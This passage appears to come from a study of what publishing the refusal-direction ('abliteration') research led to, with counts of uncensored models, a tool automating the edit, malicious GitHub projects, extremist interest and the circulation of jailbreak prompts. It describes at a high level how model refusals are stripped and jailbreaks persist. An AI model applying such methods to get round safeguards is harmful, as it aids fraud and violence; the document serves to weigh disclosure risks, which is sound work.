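Arditi and colleagues published a full description and a demonstration notebook together in the preview, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The comments give some idea of what the notebook added. One reader adapted it to run on a Llama 3 model and shared the new version. Another had reproduced the result on several models but was struggling with Llama 3, and Arditi replied with the settings his group had used.

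The notebook clearly saved these readers time, and so did an author's answers to questions, which are easy to overlook when deciding what to release. But both readers could program and seemed to understand the method, so they could probably have written their own version from the equations in the post. Without the notebook, the first working copies might have taken a few days or weeks longer.

A much larger change came roughly a year and a half later, in late 2025, when a developer who wasn't one of the paper's authors released a packaged tool that automates the edit. 10a Labs counted about 89 newly altered models a month over the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month over the four and a half months after it. The number of new accounts making such models rose from about 29 a month to 92. Just under half of the people who used the tool stopped after one model, compared with 69%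 to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods.

The tool may not account for the whole increase. In early 2026 it produced 54% of newly altered models, or roughly 180 a month at the average rate. That leaves about 155 a month made in other ways, well above the earlier total of 89. The tool may have made some of these too, because 38% of all altered models in the study had no label identifying the method or tool. New open models may also have attracted more people. Still, the jump is hard to explain without the tool, because Sokhansanj had seen growth slowing by mid-2025 and the tool made more than half of all new altered models in its first month.

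The tool automates a method that grew out of the refusal-direction paper, so the finding contributed to the increase. Withholding the paper's code would have done little to prevent it, since a capable developer could have worked from the text. Withholding the finding could have delayed it, but probably only until another group published something similar. The paper may have brought abliteration forward by some months, a much smaller effect than one might infer from the growth since 2024.

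The 10a Labs data start in January 2024, less than four months before the preview, which is too short a baseline to test this estimate. A better study would label models by method, starting with those from early 2023, and look for a change in the weeks after the preview, when there was a notebook but no polished tool.

### Edited models and printed examples

Several thousand edited models are already public. The effect of uploading another depends mostly on whether people can already get a similar copy of the same model. Young checked this before releasing edited models in November 2026. For nine of the ten starting models in the study, other people had already published versions with refusal removed. Young tested public versions for five of the nine and confirmed only that they existed for the other four. In the ethics statement, Young therefore claims that comparable models are available,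 but explicitly not that they are equally effective.

That is a better argument than a general remark that uncensored models exist, because it could have failed. If a developer had released a model that morning, there might have been no edited copy to find. Uploading one then could matter a good deal, since other people quickly take over distribution. According to 10a Labs, they repackage each altered model 2.4 times on average, usually into compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. One account's 192 altered models led to about 1,800 copies. Three accounts made 52% of all repackaged copies.

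The company's researchers also report that one of the largest repackaging accounts, which had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after they collected their data. They say downstream copies remain elsewhere.

The harmful outputs that Arditi and colleagues printed probably made much less difference. An attacker with a working edited model can generate a phishing email for the bank and language they need, which is more useful than the opening of a printed example. Any effect from a few printed examples would be very hard to detect, because millions of pages already cover the same subjects.

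### How many abliterated models there are

NPR reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. By then they had overtaken models altered in other ways, according to the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a US research consortium. In the forum thread, a member of the research team mentioned more than 2,000 abliterated models in an undated comment, and Nanda gave a figure of about 5,000 in a later one. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified about 11,000 uncensored models, a total that includes models altered by methods other than abliteration.

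| When | Source | Models included | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | NPR | Abliterated | About 600 |
| Undated | Research team's comment | Abliterated | Over 2,000 |
| August 2025 | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Uncensored by any method | About 11,000 |
| September 2025 | Sokhansanj | Repositories with keywords that suggest weakened safeguards | 8,608 |
| September 2025 to April 2026 | Nanda's comment | "Abliterated" in the name | About 5,000 |
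| January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs | Newly altered by any method | 3,471 |
| January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| May 2026 | NPR | Abliterated | Over 6,000 |

These figures don't form a single series. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which could pick up models made for writing fiction. 10a Labs started with 17,727 candidates and used GPT-5 to reject about 30% as irrelevant, but no human checked its work. The two NPR figures show growth best because they come from the same report and describe the same kind of model. Small errors couldn't account for a tenfold rise in about two years.

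### Why uploads and downloads don't measure harm

Many uploads give attackers nothing new. The most active account in Sokhansanj's data hosted 1,593 repositories, 18.5% of the total, most of them conversions of models that other people had altered. A compressed copy can still help someone whose computer couldn't run the original, but the danger doesn't grow in proportion to the number of copies in slightly different formats.

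Downloads are a slightly better measure of use. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across the whole collection, while a single ordinary model from the Qwen family had 38.4 million. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, which can overstate use when someone downloads the same model to a newly rented computer each week. The count can also understate use, because it misses copies from other sites and counts someone who downloads a model once and offers it to a thousand customers only once.

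A model's willingness to answer is also an imperfect measure of what attackers could use. Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The most compliant altered models combined several methods, so abliteration may have added to the effect of fine-tuning as well as being an alternative to it. These results are good evidence that the alterations make models more compliant. However, the scoring recorded only whether a model complied, and a model can comply with a request for a weapon by giving instructions that would fail.

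To estimate harm from these figures, somebody would have to know what users did with the answers and what they would have done without them. The developer can't see the conversations because people run these models on their own computers.

### What people have built with uncensored models

Applications give a slightly better view of how the models are used, because developers usually describe what their software is for. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. GPT-5 classed 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious.

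That label covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the missing safeguards. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. (Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval.) Most seem to have had a small audience, although criminals have no reason to star the projects they use and need only one that works.

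The timing of new applications gives little support for blaming the paper or the packaged tool. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, before the tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to a service that lets people install a model with one command. One family of uncensored models, offered by default on that service, powers 30% of the applications. The 192 models from the heavily copied account power about 7%. Application builders apparently used whatever was easiest to install, and they had enough uncensored models before the supply surged. But the data stop in early March 2026, so any effect of the tool on applications may have come later.

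Some applications also remove the need for skill or equipment. The researchers found 110 that mention Telegram, where a user can talk to a bot without installing anything. They also describe a company that sells online access to an uncensored model it commissioned from a hobbyist developer and to a model edited with the packaged tool. Such access was rarer in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on a large service that sells access to many developers' models.

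### Reports of criminal and extremist use

There is good evidence that criminals and extremists are interested in uncensored models, but the evidence that abliteration in particular has caused harm is much weaker. NPR mentions a message, found by the non-profit Counter Extremism Project, in which a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. NPR doesn't say how the model had been altered, or confirm that the person had used one.

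Schwartz's company, Alice, found a more direct case on a cybercrime forum. A user wanted help getting around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended the packaged tool. The exchange connects the refusal-direction work to someone with criminal intentions, through a tool that other people built. It is unknown whether the first user took the advice or whether it helped. Several X users also said they had made pornography with abliterated models, but it is unclear whether the pornography was illegal.

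Official statements tend to use broader terms than "abliteration." In April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) said, based on NCITE's research, that extremists were increasingly turning to "uncensored" or "unrestricted" models. Either word could also describe a model altered by fine-tuning, so the statement doesn't show that the models were abliterated.

Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures don't separate altered models from ordinary ones. The distinction matters because, as NPR points out, people have also planned mass violence with popular chatbots whose safeguards were in place. An attacker who can get help from an ordinary chatbot gains less from an abliterated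 one, apart from privacy and the certainty that it won't refuse.

Arrests and trials come months or years after the conduct, so the cases known now provide little evidence about the models people made after the tool appeared. No documented attack has depended on an abliterated model, which is mildly reassuring but does not prove that no such attack has happened.

### Where prompts for hosted models come from

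Editing weights doesn't help against a hosted model, so attackers need prompts, and they shared many with each other in the first year after ChatGPT's release. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Backes and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that circulated between December 2022 and December 2023. People increasingly shared them on websites that collect prompts rather than in ordinary online communities. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts over more than 100 days.

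Five of the prompts succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. Publication evidently didn't guarantee a quick fix. But OpenAI probably blocked the famous template that failed in Chao and colleagues' benchmark. The two results are compatible if developers eventually block the best-known prompts but leave others working for months.

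Shen and colleagues studied a period before most of the academic work on jailbreaks, and their figures don't show how many prompts in use today come from papers. These would be hard to trace because people reword prompts as they pass them on. The study does show that attackers had a large supply of prompts without researchers' help, so withholding one more ordinary prompt from a paper is unlikely to leave them with too few.

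Jailbreak methods remain usable for longer than individual prompts. Bisconti and colleagues withheld their harmful poems, but NPR still listed poetry among the ways to manipulate chatbots in May 2026. The news report mentioned poetry only in passing and didn't test it. FAR.AI's hundreds of universal jailbreaks are better evidence, because they combined public techniques, and developers could already have blocked the best-known examples of those techniques.

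A system that writes new attacks, such as ADVERSA's model or the *REPRO* code, is probably the release that stays useful to attackers longest, because it can write new prompts after a developer blocks the old ones.

Better safeguards on hosted models may also lead some people to use open models instead. The advice on the cybercrime forum was to edit an open model rather than keep trying to jailbreak a protected one. One exchange can't show how common this switch is. If it is common, publishing a way to edit open models reduces the benefit of fixing hosted ones, at least for crimes that don't need the most capable systems.

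### What defenders gained

The refusal-direction paper influenced later research. In his later comment, Nanda says it has more than 400 citations and inspired at least some work inside every frontier laboratory. One of his favourite follow-ups is a paper from Meta on guarding against the technique. He adds that, for a time, people often named the refusal-direction paper when he asked what had drawn them to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

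The defence in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* also relies on the refusal direction. But attackers continue to benefit from the same knowledge. The forum posts that link to the preview include one from September 2024 on making models refuse under chosen conditions and one from March 2025 on using knowledge of a model's internals to design attacks.

Research on defences protects people only if developers use it. In November 2026, Young found that newer open models were not consistently harder to strip of refusal, which suggests that developers had not put the finding to good use. Some releases resisted more than their predecessors, so there may be partial progress. Developers may also have tried to fix the problem and failed, or put most of their effort into hosted models, where a filter can catch what the model fails to refuse.

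Arditi and colleagues hoped to inform policymakers about how fragile these safeguards are. Nanda thinks the paper probably raised awareness but doesn't know whether that changed anything. Lawmakers have begun to pay attention. NCITE demonstrated uncensored models to members of the House Committee on Homeland Security in April 2026. Afterward, Andy Ogles, a Republican member, said he found it frightening how readily available the material was. NCITE (2026) reports another demonstration on Capitol Hill that September.

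His reaction suggests that the spread of the models alarmed lawmakers more than the scientific result did, which had been public for two years. In 2024, researchers could have made the same point by demonstrating an edited model without releasing it. That might have been less persuasive, since the legislators would have had to trust the researchers' claim that other people would soon want such a model.

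Attackers also benefited much sooner than defenders. Readers of the preview were altering new models within weeks. A developer who wanted to respond had to find a defence, train another model with it and persuade people to use that model.
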